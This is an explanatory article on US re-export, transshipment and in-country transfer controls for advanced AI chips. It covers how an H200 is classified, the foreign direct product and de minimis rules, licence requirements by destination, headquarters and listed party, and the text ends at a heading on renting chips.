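# Re-export and transshipment controls on advanced semiconductors, and how national enforcement differs

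## What re-export and transshipment mean, and how an AI chip travels

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep the chips from strengthening China's military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses.

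A control on the first sale of an AI chip has limited effect, because the chip can change country and owner several times before anyone switches it on. US companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, plants in several countries build them into servers, and traders in other countries resell many of those servers. Re-export controls govern sending an item that is subject to one country's export law from a second country to a third. Transshipment controls govern the stop on the way, where workers unload goods in one country and load them onto another carrier. Most of this traffic is lawful and routine, which is part of the reason unlawful shipments are hard to find.

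### From design to data centre

This example follows one Nvidia H200, an accelerator (a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of AI models), through an ordinary sale. The route is invented, but each step is common.

Nvidia's engineers in California send the design files to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms. TSMC forms the processor's circuits on silicon wafers. The processor is then packaged beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, much of which comes from South Korea. Nvidia buys the finished chips and sells them to a server builder, which puts eight in each machine.

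From there, chips can take several routes to a customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers who buy directly from the chip designer, from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer. They supply resellers, which are mostly small firms scattered around the world. In the example, the server builder works in Taiwan and sells to a distributor in Singapore, which sells to a local reseller. The reseller then sells to a company with a data centre in Malaysia.

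| Step | Border crossing | New owner | US term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia sends design files to the foundry | United States to Taiwan | None | Export of technology |
| Memory arrives for packaging | South Korea to Taiwan | Depends on the contract | Re-export, if US law covers the memory |
| Server builder receives the finished chip | None | Nvidia, then the server builder | In-country transfer, if the end user or end use changes |
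| Server goes to the distributor | Taiwan to Singapore | Distributor | Re-export |
| Distributor sells to the reseller | None | Reseller | In-country transfer, if the end user or end use changes |
| Reseller delivers to the data centre | Singapore to Malaysia | Data-centre company | Re-export |

The chip itself never enters the United States. US law reaches it anyway, through the foreign direct product rule, which brings some foreign-made goods under the EAR because US technology, software or equipment went into making them. (A separate "de minimis" rule frees some foreign-made goods with little controlled US content.)

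### One movement, several names

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) defines an export of goods as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. The word "transmission" covers the design files, even though no parcel leaves California. *§ 734.14 Reexport* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016) defines a re-export as the shipment or transmission of an item subject to the EAR from one country outside the United States to another.

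The US term "re-export" fits the leg from Taiwan to Singapore a little oddly, since nobody had exported the server before. BIS calls such shipments "exports from abroad" and treats them as re-exports because the goods have a link to US law. The Taiwanese authorities treat the same shipment as a plain export of goods made in Taiwan. When the server later leaves Singapore, customs statisticians would typically call that a re-export too, but because the server was made elsewhere, entered Singapore and left unchanged.

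Whether a shipment counts as an export or a re-export can decide whether a sale goes ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licence review for the H200 and comparable chips going to China or Macau, subject to a list of conditions, but only if they are exported from the United States. For re-exports, "including exports from abroad", BIS still presumes denial. An H200 flown straight from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore faces a presumption of denial, while an identical chip may get a licence if it first goes to the United States and passes a test at an independent laboratory there.

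Goods can also change hands without crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a transfer within one foreign country as a change in the item's end use or end user. The bureau's older *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) describes it more loosely, including any shipment from one person to another inside a foreign country. In the sale from distributor to reseller in Singapore, delivery to the reseller is already a transfer under the guidance, but under the regulation, which is the binding text, it is one only if the sale changes who will finally use the server, or for what.

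Now suppose the freight company routes the crate from Taiwan to Singapore through Hong Kong. The crate is in transit if it passes through without entering the local market, and it is transshipped if workers unload it and put it on another aircraft. National laws distinguish the two differently, some by whether the cargo leaves the aircraft or ship and others by whether it clears customs. The distinction mostly doesn't matter under the EAR, which treat an item that will pass through one country on its way to another as an export or re-export to the final destination. For US purposes the crate is therefore going to Singapore, although local law may still apply while the crate is in Hong Kong.

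The same provision also applies when the seller knows that the server will go straight on from Singapore to China. The shipment from Taiwan is then a re-export to China from the start, whatever delivery address is on the invoice. If the Singapore buyer really wants the server and only decides six months later to sell it to China, there are two separate re-exports, and the Taiwanese seller may have done nothing wrong. The two cases can look identical on paper because they differ in what people knew and intended at the time.

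Brokering is arranging a sale between other parties without necessarily owning or handling the goods. A consultant in Dubai who introduces the Singapore reseller to the Malaysian data centre for a commission is a broker, even though the server never goes near Dubai. A law that only stops goods at the border doesn't apply to the consultant, so a government that wants to control brokers has to regulate the deal itself.

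Unlike the terms above, diversion describes a breach. It means moving a controlled item to a user, use or place that its authorisation does not cover. A re-export may be lawful, and diversion need not involve one. The Malaysian company could divert its server by sending it to China or by handing it to an unapproved firm in Malaysia.

### How the rules identify a chip

Whether a shipment needs a US licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, and for what. The US control list classifies each item under an Export Control Classification Number. The main ones here are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers and components that contain them.

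The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the test for 3A090 mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each of these as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the operations per second on a data sheet by the bit length. The bit length is the size, in binary digits, of the larger number being multiplied. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing units, their scores are added together.

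For the H200, Nvidia's specifications give about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 495 MacTOPS:

TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the answer is the same. Data sheets often print a figure about twice as high, which relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, but the US formula uses the figure without sparsity.

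Under the 2023 text, a chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter tier, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in that tier if its "performance density", TPP divided by the area of its advanced silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of advanced silicon is controlled because its density is about 6.7. Without the density test, a designer could split a powerful chip into smaller ones, each under the TPP limit, and a customer could buy more of them. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some weaker or less dense chips. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, which exempts most gaming hardware.

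Export controls still apply when a chip is installed in a computer, because 4A090 covers any computer containing a chip that meets the 3A090.a limit. Some servers carry other numbers because they also have features, such as encryption, that belong to a different part of the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries to mark these servers. A search of shipping records for only 3A090 and 4A090 would miss them.

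Classifying a chip correctly requires information about its purpose, and a foundry has less of this than the chip's designer does. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this problem with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer or they can rebut the presumption by one of the permitted routes.

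Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. D:1 holds countries of national security concern, D:4 those of concern over missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. For export control purposes China includes Hong Kong, while the chip rules name Macau separately. The 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips going to all three D groups, except to countries that also appear in groups A:5 or A:6, which contain closer US partners. Ownership matters too, and the rules treat a company in Kuala Lumpur much like a buyer in China if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

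### How the US controls developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first chip controls in October 2022 and aimed them at China. In October 2023 it extended them to the wider set of D-group countries and to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system that also covered the weights (the learned numerical values) of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how it was unclear during that period which parts still applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since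 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the rule and adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia.

### Why resale is hard to control

Part of the difficulty is that the market includes many small resellers around the world, many of which an agency has never heard of. The agency cannot get to know them all and read their compliance manuals, as it could with three large distributors.

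AI chips are worth so much for their weight that an extra flight through another country adds almost nothing to their price. An eight-chip H200 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms and sells for around $300,000, or more than $2,000 a kilogram, and a single accelerator card is worth several times more by weight. Air freight costs a few dollars a kilogram. A quantity of chips that matters to a regulator can also fit in a consignment that would not stand out to cargo handlers.

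The paperwork is, to my mind at least as these sources present it, the deepest problem.

 

The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its guidance that a US-origin item stays subject to the EAR however many times it is re-exported, transferred or sold, and a foreign reseller who breaks the rules is liable like anyone else. But US records do not cover all of these movements. An exporter must file shipment details with the US government when goods leave the United States, but the server in the example left from Taiwan, so no such filing exists for it. Companies in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia hold the invoices and airway bills.

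Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. A seller who sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions, and may not deliberately avoid finding out. But a seller who asks sensible questions and gets plausible answers has generally done what the law requires, and may never learn the name of the final customer.

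Licence applications and export filings give BIS a running total of what companies have shipped, but the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs that would show which chips are in a building today. Documents can also be false. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are useful mostly for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers, and that these checks alone would catch only offenders of low to moderate sophistication. To find out more, US officials need to see a foreign company's books or walk through its data centre, and they usually depend on the local government for either.

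## Working out whether US law follows a chip abroad

Before the distributor in Singapore looks up any licence requirement, its compliance officer has to find out whether the server is "subject to the EAR", meaning that US export law applies to it at all. A yes doesn't mean that the sale needs a licence, since many items subject to the EAR move freely. A no means that a foreign company can usually send the item from one foreign country to another without US permission. (US citizens and companies face some further limits on what they may help with, whatever the item.)

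The officer can ask four questions, and a yes to any of them means US law applies to the chip. Is the chip of US origin? Is it in the United States, or will it pass through? Does it contain more than a small share of controlled US parts? Was it made with US technology, software or equipment?

### Origin and location

The EAR cover US-origin goods wherever they are. The origin of hardware depends mostly on where it is made, so an H200 from TSMC's plants in Taiwan is not a US-origin item, even though Nvidia designed it in California. A processor from TSMC's newer plant in Arizona would be US-origin, at least until a factory abroad builds it into something new.

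The location test is simpler, because everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods in transit from one foreign country to another. If the distributor sold a server to Brazil and the airline routed it through Miami, US law would apply while it was in Miami, whatever its origin. H200s sent to China through a US laboratory also meet this test, and the US government charges a 25% import tariff on them when they enter the country, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains.

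### Counting the US parts

According to the Congressional Research Service, a foreign-made item is subject to US controls if it contains more than a "de minimis" amount of US content. The controls can therefore apply to a machine that never enters the United States. Section 734.4 of the EAR sets the limit at 25% of the item's value for most destinations, including China, and at 10% for a few embargoed ones, such as Cuba and North Korea.

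Controlled US share = (value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the finished item) × 100

A US part counts as "controlled" only if it would need a US licence when shipped on its own to the same destination, so the same machine can have a different controlled share for each country. The calculation uses the parts' market price where the machine is built and the machine's market price where it is sold.

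In a hypothetical case, a German company builds a machine for inspecting aircraft parts and sells it to a buyer in Shanghai for $2 million. The machine contains $600,000 of US-made parts. Parts worth $440,000 would need a licence to go to China, and the rest are ordinary cables and power supplies that would not need one.

440,000 ÷ 2,000,000 × 100 = 22%

The share is below 25%, so this test does not make the machine subject to the EAR (German and EU law still apply). If the controlled parts rose in price to $520,000 and the machine still sold for $2 million, the share would be 26%, and the whole machine would be subject to the EAR, not only its US parts. If the original machine were going to a buyer in Cuba, all $600,000 of US parts would count, because almost any US part needs a licence to go there. The share would then be 30%, above the 10% limit for Cuba.

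Some products have no allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) removed it for certain advanced chipmaking tools going to Macau or a D:5 country if they contain a US-origin chip of a listed type. One such chip worth $5 in a $2 million tool, or 0.00025% of the tool's value, is enough to bring the tool under US law unless one of the country exemptions described below applies. The November 2026 rule also removes the allowance for certain data-centre uses.

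### The advanced computing rule, step by step

The remaining test, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a company made an item and, usually, on where the item is going or who will get it, rather than on a percentage. The EAR contain several such rules. A BIS chart, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), sorts them by the US technology or software used, the foreign product made, and the destination or user. Some deal with military goods, some with Russia, and some with particular companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties who may not receive specified items without a licence.

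The main one for AI chips is the advanced computing rule, 15 CFR 734.9(h). An officer applying it needs to establish three things.

The rule covers items in the 3A090 and 4A090 entries, their ".z" equivalents, and some of the related technology. It doesn't cover a less powerful chip outside these entries, however much US technology went into it.

An item can meet the production test in either of two ways, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. It may be the "direct product" (the immediate result) of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of the listed entries, which mostly concern electronics, computers and telecommunications. Or it may come from a plant outside the United States, if the plant or a "major component" of it is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. A major component is any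 equipment essential to production, including test equipment, wherever it was made. A Japanese etching machine, for example, counts if its maker used the listed US technology to produce it.

A reseller in Singapore can't inspect TSMC's production lines to check for US tools, but it probably doesn't need to. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded from supply-chain data that US tools are so common in chip factories that one can presume at least one of them helped make any given chip. BIS wrote that presumption for its equipment rules, not for 734.9(h), but the finding is about chip factories generally, and it is hard to see how an H200 could be an exception. Suppliers can also give buyers a written certificate of an item's status under these rules. BIS publishes a model certificate, which is optional and does not replace the buyer's own checks.

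The destination condition used to exclude many sales and now excludes almost none. Under the text in force in November 2024, it applied only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the item was going to one of the D-group countries covered by the 2023 licence requirement, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the condition to all foreign-produced items within the product scope "regardless of their destination" (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025). Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that the seller must still have knowledge, but only that the item is "destined worldwide", which is true of every shipment.

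The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept this worldwide scope. BIS had a practical reason to keep it. The same rule introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries that the older destination list did not include. Under the older scope, that requirement would have covered a server shipped from Texas to a Malaysian company but generally not an identical one shipped from Taiwan.

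### A Taiwanese server resold from Singapore to Malaysia

In the earlier example, a Singapore reseller ships an H200 server to a Malaysian data centre. Suppose the server sells for $300,000 and contains $20,000 of US-made parts, none of which would need a licence if shipped to Malaysia separately.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| US origin | No: factories in Taiwan made the chips and the server |
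| In or passing through the United States | No: the route is Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia |
| Controlled US content | 0 ÷ 300,000 × 100 = 0%, so no |
| Advanced computing foreign direct product rule | Yes |

For the chips, the last row is straightforward. The H200 falls under 3A090.a, TSMC makes it with US-derived equipment, and it is going somewhere.

The server has to be assessed separately from the chip, because it is a different product from a different factory. It is also on the list, under 4A090 or a ".z" entry. But 734.9(h), unlike the newer rules for chipmaking equipment, has no clause that covers a product merely because it contains a chip made on US-derived tools. To be covered, the server itself has to come from listed US technology or software, or from a plant with essential equipment that does. Servers built from Nvidia's board designs or tested on US-derived equipment will usually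 meet this condition. BIS evidently intends to cover such servers, because it wrote list entries for them, and a company that thinks it has found a gap would be wise to get BIS's written opinion before relying on it.

So the server is subject to the EAR when it leaves Taiwan, when it changes hands in Singapore and when it arrives in Malaysia, even if none of the companies handling it after Nvidia is American. In late 2024, the sale from Singapore would have been outside 734.9(h) if the Malaysian company had no Chinese parent and nobody had reason to think the server would be shipped onward. A later sale from Malaysia to China would have brought the server back under the rule.

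### The December 2024 rules for chipmaking equipment

Controls on finished chips would achieve less if China could buy the machines to make them itself. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security said Chinese companies of concern were still buying chipmaking tools made abroad with US technology, or with components that depended on it, and added two foreign direct product rules to stop this.

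Section 734.9(k) covers specified advanced tools going to Macau or a D:5 country. Section 734.9(e)(3) covers a wider range of tools, some much less advanced, when a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is a party to the deal. BIS gives that mark to companies it links to China's advanced chip production.

Both rules go one step further down the supply chain than the chip rule. A foreign tool is subject to the EAR if it merely contains something, such as a chip, that came from a plant with US-derived equipment. Nearly every modern machine contains a chip, and BIS told exporters to treat even one as a warning sign that the tool is covered and to resolve the question before going ahead with the sale. In practice, whether a tool is covered now depends mostly on its classification and its buyer, and hardly at all on how it was made.

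BIS then exempted many of the companies it had just covered. The rule lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, whose governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and can control the key tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list. A company in a listed country needs no US licence under 734.9(k) to ship a covered tool, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies in other countries can qualify if their government lists the same tools and applies the same licensing policy.

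Whether US law applies to a sale to a Footnote 5 company depends on both where the tool ships from and where the seller has its headquarters. The same rule created category 3B993, which includes some of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon.

| Seller and place of shipment | Tools that need a US licence under the Footnote 5 rule |
| --- | --- |
| Dutch company, from the Netherlands | None |
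| Chinese-owned company, from the Netherlands | 3B993 tools |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | 3B993 tools, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Dutch company, from Malaysia | 3B993 tools |
| South Korean company, from Malaysia | Nearly all the tools that the rule covers |

The United States is not one of the 33 countries either, so as the rule is worded, a US-owned factory in Malaysia is in the same position as the South Korean one.

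These exemptions remove the licence requirement but not US jurisdiction. A covered Dutch tool bound for China is still subject to the EAR, so BIS could require licences for it by changing the list of countries, without needing a new legal basis for jurisdiction. I suspect other governments have noticed this, though the rule presents the list as recognition of their own powers.

### Goods in transit

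Section 734.13(c) treats an export from the United States as going to its final destination, even if it passes through other countries, and § 734.14(c) does the same for re-exports. The officer therefore looks up the licence requirement for Malaysia, not for any country the server passes through on the way.

A false destination on the air waybill does not change which country counts as the destination if the seller has reason to know the real one. The destination is harder to determine when goods go into storage. If a distributor orders twenty servers for its Singapore warehouse and has no buyers yet, the servers are not in transit to another country, so Singapore is the destination until the distributor makes a sale. BIS tells exporters to look into orders where the final owner is uncertain, and its December 2024 guidance mentions advanced computing items as a case where a seller would typically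 know the final owner.

Section 736.2(b)(8), known as General Prohibition Eight, restricts shipments through a list of countries that includes Russia and North Korea, unless the item could lawfully go to the transit country. Mainland China and Hong Kong are not on that list, so a stop in Hong Kong does not by itself create a US licence requirement. However, BIS tells sellers to look into warning signs, including unusual routes.

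### Is this lawful?

The legal basis for controlling chips abroad is fairly secure in US domestic law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the President to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. A foreign reseller would struggle to persuade a US court that Congress meant to exclude it. But the phrase "subject to US jurisdiction" presupposes how far that jurisdiction extends, which other governments dispute.

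International law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and by its own nationals. Within limits, it also lets a state act against foreign conduct that threatens its security, and many states accept some jurisdiction over foreign conduct with substantial effects at home. Neither territory nor nationality gives the US jurisdiction when a Singaporean company sells a Malaysian one a server built in Taiwan. The US claims that its law follows the goods, or the technology behind them.

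European governments rejected the claim that US law follows goods abroad long before anyone controlled AI chips. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of US firms, and foreign firms using US technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule of international law lets a state control people abroad because of the goods they hold. A Dutch court ordered the US-owned company Sensor Nederland to deliver its equipment despite the US ban. Reagan lifted the measures in November 1982.

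Defenders of the US position have several replies. One is consent: a foundry that buys US tools knows that conditions come with them. This works better for TSMC than for a reseller three sales later, and the European Community argued in 1982 that private agreements could not give a state jurisdiction it otherwise lacked. Another is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad unless some rule forbids it. Critics answer that later practice expects a genuine connection between the state and the conduct. (The same judgment also says that a state may not enforce its law on another's territory without permission.)

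The security argument seems the strongest of these. If advanced chips would help a rival's military, a state has an obvious interest in where they end up, whoever sells them. But the argument fits a shipment to China best. It supports US control of a server sale between Singapore and Malaysia only because of the risk that the server will go on to China. The traditional examples of this kind of jurisdiction, such as counterfeiting a state's currency, are also much narrower than a worldwide trade rule.

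In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the equipment controls as equal treatment, arguing that tools already restricted when they came from the United States should also be restricted when made abroad with US technology. This is more a reason for wanting the rule than a basis for the right to make it. The connection to the US also weakens with each step, from a US-made chip, to a foreign chip made on a US-derived machine, to a foreign machine containing such a chip. No international court has ruled on the chip controls, so whether the US has that right remains an open question, and exempting 33 countries makes the governments best placed to object less likely to do so.

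### Why foreign companies comply anyway

Most large companies comply without waiting for lawyers to settle whether US law applies. In May 2020 BIS widened a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei was one of TSMC's biggest customers, but TSMC depended more on US machines, spare parts and design software, so it stopped taking new orders from Huawei and ended shipments that September.

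The United States can put pressure on a foreign firm without sending anyone abroad. It can forbid US companies to supply the firm, fine the firm's US business or seize its assets in the country. Dollar transfers between foreign companies also usually pass through banks in the United States, which brings part of the deal onto US territory. A bank worried about its own access to dollars may refuse a customer long before BIS starts investigating.

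In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explicitly warns governments as well as companies. It says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that these countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign persons involved could be placed on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving exports. Companies with a large business in China also face pressure not to comply, since Chinese law can penalise them for following some foreign restrictions.

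US re-export controls work best on companies with a lot to lose. TSMC, a large server builder or an international bank will often refuse a doubtful sale even where its own country's law allows it. The same US rules apply to a small reseller with no US suppliers, few assets and a name its owners can easily change, but the threat of losing the American market matters much less to it.

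## Deciding whether a re-export needs a US licence

Once the compliance officer in Singapore knows that US law applies to the server, the officer has to find out whether the sale needs a licence. For AI chips, any one of four things can create the requirement: the destination country, where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, the involvement of a listed party, or how the buyer will use the chips. If the sale needs a licence, the officer then looks up the review policy, which is how BIS has committed to approaching applications of that kind.

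The table applies these tests to an invented order of 1,000 H200s leaving Taiwan in December 2026.

| Buyer and use | US licence? | Deciding test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, serving local customers | Yes | Destination |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company, serving local customers | No, if the seller files reports | Exclusion for US-headquartered buyers |
| Japanese company in Japan, serving local customers | No | None applies |
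| Japanese subsidiary of a Beijing company | Yes | Headquarters |
| Japanese company on the Entity List | Yes | Listed party |
| Japanese company that will rent all the chips to a Beijing company | Yes | End use |

Running every test is worthwhile even after the first yes, because exclusions and review policies differ between tests. For example, the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers removes only one destination requirement.

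### Where the chips are going

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere. The November 2026 rule replaced that with a requirement covering two sets of countries. One is the older set of D-group countries, excluding close US partners but including Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates. The other is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

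The requirement covers sales inside these countries as well as shipments to them. In the running example, shipping the server from Taiwan to the Singapore distributor now needs a licence, and so does shipping it from Singapore to the Malaysian data centre. The sale between distributor and reseller needs one if it counts as an in-country transfer. These steps don't necessarily need three applications, because one application can name the intermediaries along with the final user. But the distributor has to know who the final user is, and distributors often order stock before finding a customer.

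According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which broadly lets companies outside China move chips for development, production or storage without applying for a licence each time. Without such an exception, a plant in Malaysia that tests or assembles servers would need a licence for its own components. The rule also gave some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

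The exclusion for US companies applies only in the five newly added countries. There, a seller needs no licence on destination grounds if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The seller must file reports instead, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Whoever makes the shipment must file them, so a Singaporean reseller supplying an American cloud company's site in Johor would have to report the sale to the US government.

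The American company can order servers without waiting for a licence, which gives it a large commercial advantage over a French or Malaysian competitor nearby. The security argument for treating them differently is that US authorities can demand records from an American parent and punish it at home. But the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of who uses its machines. An American cloud company that rents a large part of its Johor site to a Chinese customer still needs a licence under the end-use control described below.

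### Where the buyer has its headquarters

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a buyer anywhere outside the United States if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Under destination rules alone, a company in Beijing could set up a subsidiary in Tokyo and buy chips there without a licence.

Applying this means tracing the buyer's ownership upwards. Suppose a Kuala Lumpur data-centre company belongs to a Singapore holding company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands company, which belongs to a group run from Shenzhen. The buyer's registration papers show a Malaysian company with a Singaporean shareholder and don't mention Shenzhen. The law-firm alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advises exporters to trace ultimate beneficial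 ownership, meaning the people or companies at the top of the ownership chain.

Some cases are hard to decide even with a full ownership chart. A company whose Chinese founders have moved its head office to Singapore may have no parent in China. The same is true of a joint venture in which Chinese investors hold 40% and nobody has a majority. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks data centres, foundries and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This search is wider than the licence test, so it will turn up minority stakes that don't trigger the headquarters-based licence requirement but do call for more questions.

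#### Was there a gap between May 2025 and May 2026?

For about a year, exporters disagreed about whether the headquarters requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS answered the question on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which also explains how the confusion arose. The 2023 requirement was in § 744.23 of the EAR and covered both tiers of chips. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part on the stricter tier, which includes the H200, to § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

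An exporter with an order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary then had reason to ask whether it needed a licence, because the only provision requiring one was now part of a requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. BIS replied in the guidance that it had stopped enforcing only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, and that the headquarters requirement was older. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described the Commerce Department as having opened a loophole itself and left it open for a year, and reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped through it.

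BIS has the better legal argument. A promise not to enforce a regulation doesn't repeal it, and the text in force throughout that year required a licence for the sale. The requirement for the weaker tier had never been removed from § 744.23, so under the rival reading a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would, oddly, have needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for an H200.

The exporters' stronger argument is that they lacked fair warning. BIS took a year to explain which parts of a rule it was ignoring, and by its own account it issued the guidance because companies had asked. The guidance also gives mixed signals about sales already made. It refers companies to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests that BIS did not consider all the sales lawful. Yet it allows bona fide data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips "until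 further notice". A company that sold to a Chinese subsidiary in late 2025 has reason to worry about enforcement, even though its customer can keep the servers running for now.

#### The designer's headquarters

The November 2026 rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a when the chip's designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of the designer's ultimate parent can have the same effect. If a start-up in Singapore sends TSMC a new processor design, TSMC may therefore need a US licence to ship the finished chips, where a declaration about the design might previously have been enough.

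### Listed parties and the 50 percent rule

The officer also checks everyone in the deal against US lists of restricted parties. For most companies on the Entity List, a seller needs a licence for anything subject to the EAR, even an office laptop, and can't use most licence exceptions. A separate list of denied persons names people and companies barred from any part in US exports, and a seller normally can't apply for a licence to deal with them.

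Software can screen names in seconds, but subsidiaries are harder to screen. For years BIS treated a listed company's subsidiary as a separate legal person. A seller could supply the subsidiary unless BIS had listed it too, although the connection was a warning sign to look into. A listed company could therefore keep buying through an affiliate with a different name.

In September 2025 BIS adopted a 50 percent rule, often called the Affiliates Rule. Under it, a foreign company counts as listed if listed parties own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, and their shares add up:

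Listed ownership = 30% (listed company A) + 25% (listed company B) = 55%

A company with those shareholders needs the same licences as its listed owners, even if it isn't on any list itself. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. A seller who knows that a listed party holds a stake but can't find out its size must resolve the question or apply for a licence.

BIS suspended the 50 percent rule for one year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. Anyone screening a buyer from that date has to check the current EAR for an extension, because a company that is otherwise an ordinary customer can count as a listed party under the rule.

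For AI chips, the headquarters requirement covers many of the same companies as the 50 percent rule, because many of the listed companies that want the chips are Chinese. But if A and B in the example are both Chinese and neither controls the company, it may have no ultimate parent. The headquarters test might then not cover it, though the 50 percent rule would. Only the headquarters test covers a wholly owned subsidiary of an unlisted Beijing company.

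### Renting chips instead of buying them

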